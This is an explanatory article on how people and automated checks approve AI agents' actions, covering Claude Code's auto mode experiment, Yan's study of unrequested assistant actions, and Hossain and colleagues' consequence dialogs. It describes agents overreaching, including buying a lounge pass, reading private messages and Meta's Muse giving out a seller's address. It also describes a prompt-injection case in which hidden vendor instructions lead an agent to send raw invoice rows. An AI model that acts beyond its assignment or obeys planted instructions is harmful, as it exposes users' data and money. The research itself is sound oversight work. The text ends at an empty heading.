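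Those 6 catches amount to one per 176 dangerous commands, so if such commands are rare, developers would have to answer many requests for each extra catch. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer who answered 50 requests on each of 220 working days would meet 11 dangerous ones a year. At the testers' level of attention, that developer would catch something the check had missed about once in 16 years, after answering some 176,000 requests.

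A more attentive person who caught half of the 116 commands that the check allowed would raise the combined figure to 94.5 percent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering article, acknowledges that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

It also matters whether the check or the person makes the final decision. If the check only gave advice, the testers' answers would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it would otherwise have blocked. People would presumably look harder at a request with a warning, but Anthropic's testers saw no warnings, so the experiment can't show how much harder.

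### Nothing of their own at stake

A developer who approves `git clean -fdx` at work may lose the only copy of the payment passwords, but the testers were working in a borrowed project and lost nothing by approving it. Some of the 910 who approved may have seen the danger and decided, correctly, that it didn't matter here. Their approval would not be a use error, since they got the result they expected. Anthropic reports only whether testers approved. Device engineers would also have interviewed them afterward to find out what they had noticed.

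Browser research gives some idea of how much this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warning that appears when a browser can't verify a website's identity. In a 2007 study, 57 people saw the warning while logging in to a bank, some with their own passwords and others playing a role with fake ones. Overall, 53 percent continued past the warning, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, 46 percent of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

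Anthropic's testers therefore probably did worse than developers would with their own files, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Even if developers at work caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would catch 54 percent, well below the check's 89 percent.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic compared the two reviewers only on dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would score 100 percent on those but would also block all legitimate work. Judging either reviewer therefore also requires its legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, authorized requests that it approves. Anthropic has a related figure for the check from other data, in which it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, so it is unlikely to have scored well by blocking indiscriminately.

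There is no figure for how often the testers refused harmless requests, although they answered dozens of ordinary prompts in the longer sessions. If they refused about 3 percent of them, as Claude Code users do with requests in general, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones to some extent. A rate of 14 percent would mean that their answers did not depend on whether a command was dangerous.

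Because each tester saw one dangerous command, the result doesn't show whether about 14 percent of testers would catch nearly every such command and the rest almost none, or whether every tester would catch about one in seven. In the first case, a company could use repeated tests to find its good reviewers and give them the risky requests. That wouldn't work in the second case, because every tester would miss most dangerous commands.

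Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, and a low score for people makes that decision look better. The choice of commands could also favor the check, because Anthropic designed it to block irreversible and destructive actions, and a "clearly dangerous" command is likely to be one of those. The check may do worse when an action is dangerous mainly because the user never asked for it. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach.

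Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in his comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that it still missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. It would be just as useful for another team to repeat the experiment with the testers, using its own commands and publishing them along with the answers to the harmless prompts.

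### Why people caught less in longer sessions

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognize, at least for a model.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 17 percent and the 5 percent come from different people. The difference looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared or how many testers were in each group. If the late group had only 100 people, 5 catches would be compatible with a true catch rate from about 2 to 11 percent.

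The people who reach 50 prompts may also differ from the rest. If half of the testers were careful and caught 30 percent of dangerous commands, while the other half were hasty and caught 4 percent, the average early in a session would be 17 percent. Careful testers would read more slowly, so fewer of them would reach the fiftieth prompt in the time available. If only 1 in 26 of those who reached it were careful, the average would fall to 5 percent even though nobody had become less attentive. Such an extreme shift seems unlikely, so differences between people probably don't explain the whole drop, but they could explain part of it. Longer sessions may also have involved harder tasks, which leave less attention for prompts.

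If individual testers did become less careful, the simplest possible explanation is tiredness. Another is habituation, which can happen even to a rested person. In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, people described clicking through prompts that had become familiar, but also skipping review under time pressure, which is a third possible explanation.

Learned trust is another possible explanation, and it can be reasonable. Suppose a tester starts out considering every rate of harmful requests equally likely. After n harmless requests in a row, the tester's probability that the next one is harmful is 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 7 after 5 requests and 1 in 52 after 50. A person with limited time has good reason to read the fifty-first request less closely than the sixth, even though the experiment counts a missed harmful request as a failure.

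Anthropic favors trust as the explanation for a similar trend over a longer period. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works when a mistake takes ten minutes to unfold, but not when a command sends away a password in a second. People who distrust the agent are also more likely to give it up, so those who reach 750 sessions are a self-selected group.

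Rarity may also reduce detection. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock asked three groups to sort malicious emails from legitimate ones. Malicious messages made up 20 percent of the emails in one group, 5 percent in another and 1 percent in the third. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that people detected them less accurately at 1 percent. In Anthropic's experiment, a dangerous command made up 20 percent of the prompts a tester had seen if it arrived fifth, and 2 percent if it arrived fifty-first.

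Each of these explanations suggests a different remedy. A break should help if people are tired, and an unfamiliar-looking prompt should help if they are habituated. If they have come to trust the agent, seeing it make a mistake might make them careful again. If dangerous commands are too rare, more frequent test items should help. Experimenters could try these remedies separately, giving each person several dangerous commands at random positions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids one of the difficulties by following the same code reviewers over time.

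If the decline had not occurred and all 1,053 testers had performed like those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have gone through. Because testers missed most of the commands even within the first prompts, tiredness from the session can't be the main cause. Testers may have brought habits from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a practice project.

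### Earlier research on warnings and permissions

Habits from elsewhere are plausible because researchers have found them with other security messages. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* used brain scans to look for the same effect, since nerve cells respond less to a picture they have already processed. *When information security depends on font size* summarizes research indicating that habituation can also carry over to a warning people have never seen, if it resembles familiar notifications. A dangerous command in the usual grey box would be such a warning.

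Phone apps provide an early example of people overlooking permissions. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that listed what an app could access before a user installed it. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 17 percent of participants in their laboratory experiment looked at the permissions during installation, and 42 percent did not know that permissions existed. Work on consent notices for websites and apps suggests a similar problem, and Yan cites it to support the concern that each additional prompt may make the others less effective.

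But people do not ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use in May and June 2013. Users continued to the site after only 7.2 percent of Firefox's warnings about malicious software, compared with 70.2 percent of Chrome's warnings about unverified websites.

The two figures are hard to compare because the warnings were not equally accurate. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, so continuing was almost always a bad idea. Warnings about unverified sites often appeared because the owner had set up the site badly, so a user who continued might have been careless or might have known the site was safe. Akhawe and Felt could not tell these users apart by counting clicks.

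The researchers therefore looked at how quickly people decided. Among Chrome users who continued past a warning about an unverified site, 47 percent decided within 1.5 seconds. The same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of error faster and more often than the rarer ones. The researchers consider this consistent with warning fatigue, although people might also have learned that the common error was usually harmless.

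Two of their findings are relevant to permission prompts. Extra clicks did not seem to deter people. Of those who made the first two of Firefox's three clicks, 84 percent made the last one. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6 percent of warnings, so an agent's maker who puts the important consequence of a command behind a "details" button should expect very few people to see it.

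### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though its earlier engineering article gave 93 percent. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. They may well be, but the rate is poor evidence for it because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably safe and routine.

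Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all 50, along with 250 harmless requests, perhaps because another approach would be quicker. A careless reviewer never notices danger but refuses 300 harmless requests for similarly ordinary reasons.

| | Harmful requests approved (of 50) | Harmless requests approved (of 9,950) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0 | 9,700 | 97% |
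| Careless reviewer | 50 | 9,650 | 97% |

The two have the same approval rate, but the first stops every harmful action and the second stops none. To see why, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, U the unsafe approval rate and L the legitimate approval rate. The overall approval rate is then

hU + (1 − h)L

When h is 0.005, raising U from 0 to 1 changes the overall rate by only half a percentage point, so the rate depends almost entirely on how people answer harmless requests.

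A 97 percent approval rate would prove that harmful requests were getting through if more than 3 percent of requests were harmful, since there would be too few refusals to cover them all. If 10 percent were harmful, for instance, people would be approving at least 7 in 10 of those. Nobody knows the true share for Claude Code, but it is probably far below 3 percent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents on Anthropic's public programming interface, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, Anthropic found. Most irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email, are presumably what the user wanted. (Some harmful actions can be undone, so this is only a rough guide.)

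The experiment with the testers avoids this problem because every seeded command was harmful. The share of commands approved is therefore the unsafe approval rate, with no need to estimate how many requests were dangerous. The approval rate from real use has the advantage that people had their own files at stake, but it can't replace the seeded test because more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

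Anthropic's second argument is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't approve everything, but a plan gives them many more reasons to object. They may dislike the approach, want a smaller change or remember something they forgot to mention, and rejecting the plan is a convenient way to get a revised one. Once they have agreed on a plan, they have good reason to approve the commands that carry it out. The rejection rates could therefore differ this much even if people read plans and permission requests with equal care.

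Asking the same person about both kinds of review gives better evidence that people scrutinize commands less than code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 percent among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so careful code reviewers are not necessarily careful about commands.

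Developers who knew about the risks did not report being more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. The figures are self-reported, so they can't show how many harmful actions anyone approved.

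Users' settings give some of the clearest signs that people want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent have a rule for a program such as Python, which can run almost anything. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. If they are percentages of the people with rules, about a quarter of all active users have a very broad one. Either way, a developer who chose "don't ask again for python3" in the web shop would be creating a kind of rule that many Claude Code users already have.

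Sixty-two percent of users have at some time either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some people use it inside a sandbox, where it may be sensible, so these choices don't prove carelessness. But the 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see. When someone has turned the prompts off, every harmful command runs without being counted in that rate.

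## People without software backgrounds approving everyday actions

Some testers who approved a dangerous command may not have understood it. An agent that handles email, travel and shopping can describe most of its actions in words anyone can follow, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but its users may still approve things they never asked for. In August 2026, Yan tested how often people do this, and whether it helps to let them set rules before the agent starts.

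According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, people who use the Claude apps can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. For example, they can let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan recruited US residents online and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 people in the analysis each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, with email in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and everyone saw the same plain descriptions of them. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, including a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet,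 reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny all 18 actions.

A second group of 44 participants had an automated reviewer, a language model that had judged each action beforehand and could either allow it or refer it to the participant. It allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions. The three required actions it referred were booking the ride, deleting a duplicate itinerary and moving a promotional email to the trash.

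The remaining 35 people first set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Allow" let the assistant act without checking, "ask" showed a prompt each time, and "never" blocked that kind of action for the rest of the session. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

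### Less protection and little time saved

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | At most 97.1% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

People who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

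All three groups completed nearly all the required actions. In the rules group, "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions, so that group could have completed at most 97.1 percent.

In Yan's study, the group that reviewed every action allowed 94.1 percent of required actions but also 40.3 percent of overreach, meaning actions that nobody had requested. The participants could therefore tell the two kinds of action apart to some extent. Anthropic's experiment with developers lacked this comparison.

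With user-set rules, the number of prompts per person fell from 18.0 to 10.9. Five prompts disappeared because harmless actions outside the categories never needed approval, so someone who chose "ask" for everything would still have seen only 13. The participants' choices removed only about two more.

The rules group also saved little time. They spent about 13 seconds less in total, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Setting the rules took about 31 of their 129 seconds. Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use because people set the rules only once. If people didn't change their rules, a second day like the first would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

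### How "ask" returned the decisions to the prompt

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of them chose "ask" in all four categories.

These 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, where participants approved 133 and refused 66. Overall, 148 overreach actions ran, nine out of ten of them because a participant had approved them at the prompt.

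The few firm rules therefore blocked twice as much overreach as they let through. The participants' shortfall came entirely from how they answered their 199 prompts. If they had answered as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61 percent of all overreach, slightly more than that group did.

One reason for choosing "ask" is that the categories were broad. Spending money covered both the ride that the trip required and the lounge pass that it did not, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate there, though participants could not have known this in advance. Only 10 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54 percent of overreach instead of 40 percent.

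Participants also hesitated to set firm rules when their own views were consistent. Before the simulated day, they had said whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in two examples from each category. They gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of the 140 pairs, and set an "ask" rule for 53 of those, which seems sensible. In 22 pairs, they chose "automatically" twice or "never" twice, but they set the matching rule for only 11 of those and an "ask" rule for 10.

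Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone can object to an assistant reading their private messages and still hesitate to forbid it, because they might need an address from an old message next week. "Ask" keeps that possibility open, but it protects the messages only if the person refuses when prompted.

People may be more willing to make lasting decisions when the rules are narrower. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people whether an imagined assistant could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. Participants answered "always share" 33.8 percent of the time and "never share" 10.7 percent, so 44.5 percent of their answers also settled future requests, compared with 18.6 percent of Yan's rules. They chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of requests about entertainment but only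 22.2 percent of those about finance. The comparison with Yan's study is rough, partly because Wu, Yang and colleagues told participants that they were training the assistant, which may have encouraged lasting answers.

Some developers also prefer to decide each time, although many others save rules that allow broad sets of actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 percent of respondents said they refuse to give blanket permission and want to be asked.

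### Rules that reach too far or not far enough

In Yan's experiment, only 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, but such a rule can do damage because the agent then acts without asking. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Meta's agent Muse gave a man's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. The seller, Matt Robb, says a standing setting for Facebook Marketplace messages made this possible, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes). He had expected to be asked again before anyone visited. He was out when the buyer came for the keyboard, and the buyer left without it after waiting about 20 minutes.

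Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote a few days after Muse launched that it was unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. If Robb had given it permission to reply, he misjudged the scope of that permission, because a reply can contain an address and an invitation. A developer makes the same mistake by thinking "don't ask again" covers only one command.

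An "Ask" setting may also not prompt the user every time. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be prompted every time.

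Yan's participants did not face this problem, because Yan had checked by hand which category each action belonged to. A real product would need software to sort the actions. Yan built a version in which a language model reads each tool's description, and compared its labels for 120 tools with those of three human annotators. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the model's labels failed to block 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. The rules group's result, blocking 40 percent of overreach, therefore depended on more accurate sorting than a product could currently rely on.

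### Approval rates at the prompt

People who had set their own rules were the most likely to approve each of the seven overreach actions when it triggered a prompt.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
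| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All overreach prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

These percentages don't show that setting rules makes people less careful at the prompt. Everyone in the first two groups saw a prompt for all seven actions, but people in the rules group saw one only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. The 10 people who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused to let the assistant read their messages, but they didn't see that prompt. Leaving them out makes the group look more permissive than it was, while leaving out the people who chose "allow" has the opposite effect.

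But the missing prompts can't explain the whole difference. Even if participants in the rules group had also seen prompts for the other 46 overreach actions and refused them all, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent, still 14 percentage points above the first group's rate.

The remaining difference could come from how Yan formed the groups. Yan first assigned people at random, but exclusions left 34 in the approve-everything group, 44 in the automated review group and only 16 in the rules group. Yan then recruited more people for the rules group alone, adding 19 to the analysis. These later participants don't seem to have caused the difference. Among the original 94 people, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approve-everything group, so the later participants made the gap smaller.

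The original split is still puzzling because chance would produce one this uneven less than once in 500 times if people were equally likely to end up in each group. The study may have assigned people to the groups with unequal probability, or more people may have given up when they had to set rules first. Yan's analysis includes only people who finished. If those who gave up were more cautious than those who stayed, the rules group would look more permissive than it really was, even among the original participants.

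Perhaps setting rules did affect people's answers. Someone who chose "ask" may see the prompt as a sign that the assistant is respecting their wishes, and trust it more. People with automated review had read that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which may have made them suspicious. Yan did not collect participants' reasons, so these explanations are guesses.

Approval fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the rules group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything and spent slightly longer on each one, about 9 seconds compared with 8. Participants didn't seem to notice the weaker protection, since all three groups reported a high sense of control.

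### Misreading, forgetting and wanting the extra

A person who approves an overreach action may have misread it. For example, someone in a hurry might confuse the old work timesheet with the duplicate itinerary the assistant was supposed to delete. Misreading is a less plausible explanation for approving "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass".

Other participants may have understood the action but lost track of the assignment. Calling the airport to confirm a flight sounds like part of preparing for a trip, and participants approved it 98 times out of 109. They may have thought they had asked for the call, or known they hadn't and seen no harm in it.

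In that last case, the person's preference differs from the assignment. The earlier questions give some idea of how common this was, because they covered actions similar to six of the seven unrequested ones (all except the airport call). In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned something the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of these (43 percent) and 78 of the other 112 (70 percent). Earlier preferences therefore influenced their decisions, and about three quarters of the approvals did not contradict an earlier "never".

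The 24 contradictory approvals are the most likely to be errors, but some may not be. Participants were asked whether the assistant should act "on its own", so a participant who answered "never" may have meant "never without my permission". Others may have changed their minds when they saw that the insurance cost only $12.

Wu, Yang and colleagues separated misunderstanding from preference more directly. Their participants first picked out the data they thought the assistant needed for a task, then decided what it could share. When a request was for unnecessary data, participants agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time if they had wrongly judged it necessary, and still agreed 38 percent of the time if they had correctly judged it unnecessary.

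Displaying the assignment in the dialog would therefore probably do little for people who know that a request is unnecessary and agree anyway.

### Whether approving a welcome extra is an error

Yan distinguishes task authorization from personal preference. Task authorization depends on what the assignment required, while personal preference depends on whether the participant wanted the assistant to take an action automatically, after asking, or never. The two can conflict, since a participant might prefer to book the ride to the airport themselves even though the trip required one, or might be glad of a lounge pass during a long wait even though nobody asked for one.

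A traveler who reads that the pass costs $25, wants it and approves it has not made a use error, because the result is what the traveler intended. The approval also authorizes the purchase, even though the original assignment did not. People would not usually blame a human assistant for asking "Shall I add insurance?" In the rules group, 60 percent of overreaching actions ran. Because some of those approvals may have been intended, 60 percent is an upper limit on the share of overreaching actions that were use errors, and the true share could be much lower.

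Even so, a designer shouldn't ignore the assignment just because the user is happy. Private messages contain other people's words, and an employer may still need the old timesheet. Users may also welcome an action because they don't know enough about it. For instance, the prompt for reading bank transactions describes what the assistant will read, but a user may not think about where the information could go afterward.

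An unrequested action can also be a sign of an attack. Yan adapted the distinction between required and additional actions from AgentDojo, a set of security tests in which an attacker causes the additional actions by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. A prompt to approve a purchase the attacker wants could look just like a prompt to approve a helpful extra, so people who regularly accept plausible extras will probably accept some of the attacker's purchases too.

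Many people already treat a request that doesn't fit the task as a warning. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3 percent of respondents said they were less likely to grant such a request. But they can judge the fit only if they see a request. One developer in the interviews gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which the permission covered but the assignment did not.

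To count use errors, a researcher would need to know whether people realized an action was unrequested when they approved it, and whether they were content with the result. Yan's final screen covered the second point by letting participants mark every action that had run as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Their answers would be the best available evidence of how many approvals were mistakes, but the paper doesn't report them.

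Those answers would still be about a scripted day, and it is hard to have a firm preference about a stranger's bank records. Like Anthropic's testers, the participants had nothing of their own at stake, so they probably approved more than they would in real life. But seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than people would tolerate from an assistant they used every day, and this may have made participants unusually alert.

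## Four approval dialogs compared on the same requests

An agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and its user has told it that the outside auditor should receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Approving the request would still send the auditor the raw invoice rows, against the user's instruction.

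*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on four ways of presenting such a request. Yan's participants could recognize each unrequested action by comparing its description with the day's goals. That comparison would not reveal the problem in this example, because sending a file to the auditor is part of the assignment.

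### Why the last action looks harmless

If the agent had followed its instructions and put only totals in `report.csv`, the request to send the file would have looked the same. A person or automatic check that sees only the request has to give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one. Reading the request more carefully doesn't help, because the difference is in the earlier steps.

In this example, the user could open the attachment and see the rows. But a file's contents don't always show where the data came from. A table of average salaries can look the same whether the agent calculated it from a published survey or from confidential payroll records.

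Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as when the agent tries to send a file to a prohibited recipient. Highlighting the recipient would help with a local violation like this one, but not with the invoices.

Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is small enough not to need approval, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Even a perfectly accurate check of individual purchases would miss this, because it keeps no running total.

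A check can also come too early. In one of their insurance examples, a manager has to see any account with more than $250,000 in recent losses. The software checks an account when its losses are $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but the software doesn't repeat the check. An approval dialog has the same weakness if an agent can add to a file after the user has agreed to send it.

Even someone who reviews the whole case at the end can miss the problem if earlier summaries left out the evidence. Another of the insurance examples begins with five facts that call for a closer look, including pending litigation. Each step summarizes its input accurately but leaves out a little, and the final approver sees only one of the five facts. These examples are constructed, so they don't measure how often such violations happen, but they show that a more attentive reviewer would not always prevent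 them.

### Tracking where a file came from

To warn the user about `report.csv`, the software has to track what data went into it. Security engineers have long done this, and they call it information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic tool, a label that stays with data throughout its life in a system and marks it as, for example, secret or public. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this tracking to enforce security rules on agents automatically. Hossain and colleagues also use it to give a person evidence to read.

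Their system records the actions the agent actually takes, with their exact inputs and effects, and ignores the agent's own account. From these records, it builds a graph of which files the agent derived from others, which it copied, and who received access. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read. If L(z) is the recorded ancestry of z, then

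L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The symbol ⊇ means that L(z′) contains at least everything on the right. If the agent copies the invoice rows into a draft and then turns the draft into `report.csv`, the rows remain in the ancestry of `report.csv`, whatever the agent names the intermediate files.

The rule is deliberately cautious, since an agent may read a file without using anything from it. Ancestry alone also isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because legitimate totals come from the same raw rows. The system therefore has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them, and compare that with the words "summary totals only".

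The comparison returns "unknown" if the relevant history is incomplete, "violation" if the action's effect would break the user's rules, and "allowed" otherwise. Keeping "unknown" separate from "allowed" matters because a gap in the record is not evidence of safety. If the agent used a tool that keeps no log, the raw rows could be missing from the recorded ancestry but still be in the file. Treating every gap as a violation would also be wrong, since many of these requests are harmless. Kurady and colleagues point out that when a step deletes evidence instead of marking it as set aside, no later check can fill the gap.

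### What each dialog showed

The four dialogs give the reviewer progressively more help.

| Dialog | Exact arguments | User's instruction | Earlier steps | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | No | No | No | No |
| Exact arguments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chronological log | Yes | Yes | In order of time | No |
| Consequence dialog | Yes | Yes | Linked to the consequence | Yes |

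For the invoices, a short description might be "Send the report to the auditor". A dialog with the exact arguments also shows the tool, the file and the recipient. The chronological log adds the user's original instruction and every recorded step, including the agent's selection of raw rows. A reviewer with this log has all the facts but must find the relevant step and connect it to the attachment, and a long log is hard to read.

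The consequence dialog arranges the same facts differently. It quotes the instruction at the top and lists the exact transfer next to the file's history. Text directly above the buttons states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The reviewer can open the two highlighted steps that support this statement. The dialog doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction. If it had displayed a verdict, the experiment could not have separated the benefit of organizing the facts from the benefit of giving the answer.

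Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each dialog. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, six that were harmless and six that violated the user's instructions. The requests came from a fixed set of scenarios of up to 12 steps, involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The study produced 960 decisions, 240 for each dialog.

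### How much information and organization helped

| | Short description | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Consequence dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
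| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score | .210 | .187 | .164 | .143 |

The Brier score measures calibration, or how well people's confidence matched their results. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so 0 is perfect, and someone who always said they were 50 percent sure would score .250. People with the short description scored only a little better than .250.

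Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the short description to the consequence dialog. Most of the drop, 22.5 points, came with the exact arguments and the log. The log dialog added the user's instruction and the earlier steps together, so the experiment can't show which helped more. Participants were also judging someone else's instructions. A real user who wrote "summary totals only" an hour ago may still remember it and gain less from seeing it again.

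The log and the consequence dialog contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organization. The raw difference in unsafe approvals was 8.3 percentage points. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a difference of −7.9 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Organizing the facts could therefore prevent about one unsafe approval in every five requests, have no effect, or make decisions slightly worse.

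If the uncertainty is roughly normally distributed, the chance that organization helped is about 90 percent. That justifies testing the design again but not relying on it. Another experiment would need about 90 people per dialog, instead of 20, to have a good chance of confirming an improvement of this size. With only 20, a few people can decide the result. If two unusually trusting people in the log group each approved all six unsafe requests, where a typical person might approve one, they would account for the entire difference of 10 approvals.

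The estimates for the other outcomes are similarly uncertain. Legitimate approvals were 1.7 points lower with the consequence dialog than with the log (−10.9 to 7.5), and comprehension was 5.1 points higher (−4.1 to 14.8). The firmest result is that people decided about 5 seconds faster with the consequence dialog (0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Both dialogs took about twice as long as the short description and felt much more demanding, which would matter to someone who answers 50 requests a day.

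### Discrimination and readiness to refuse

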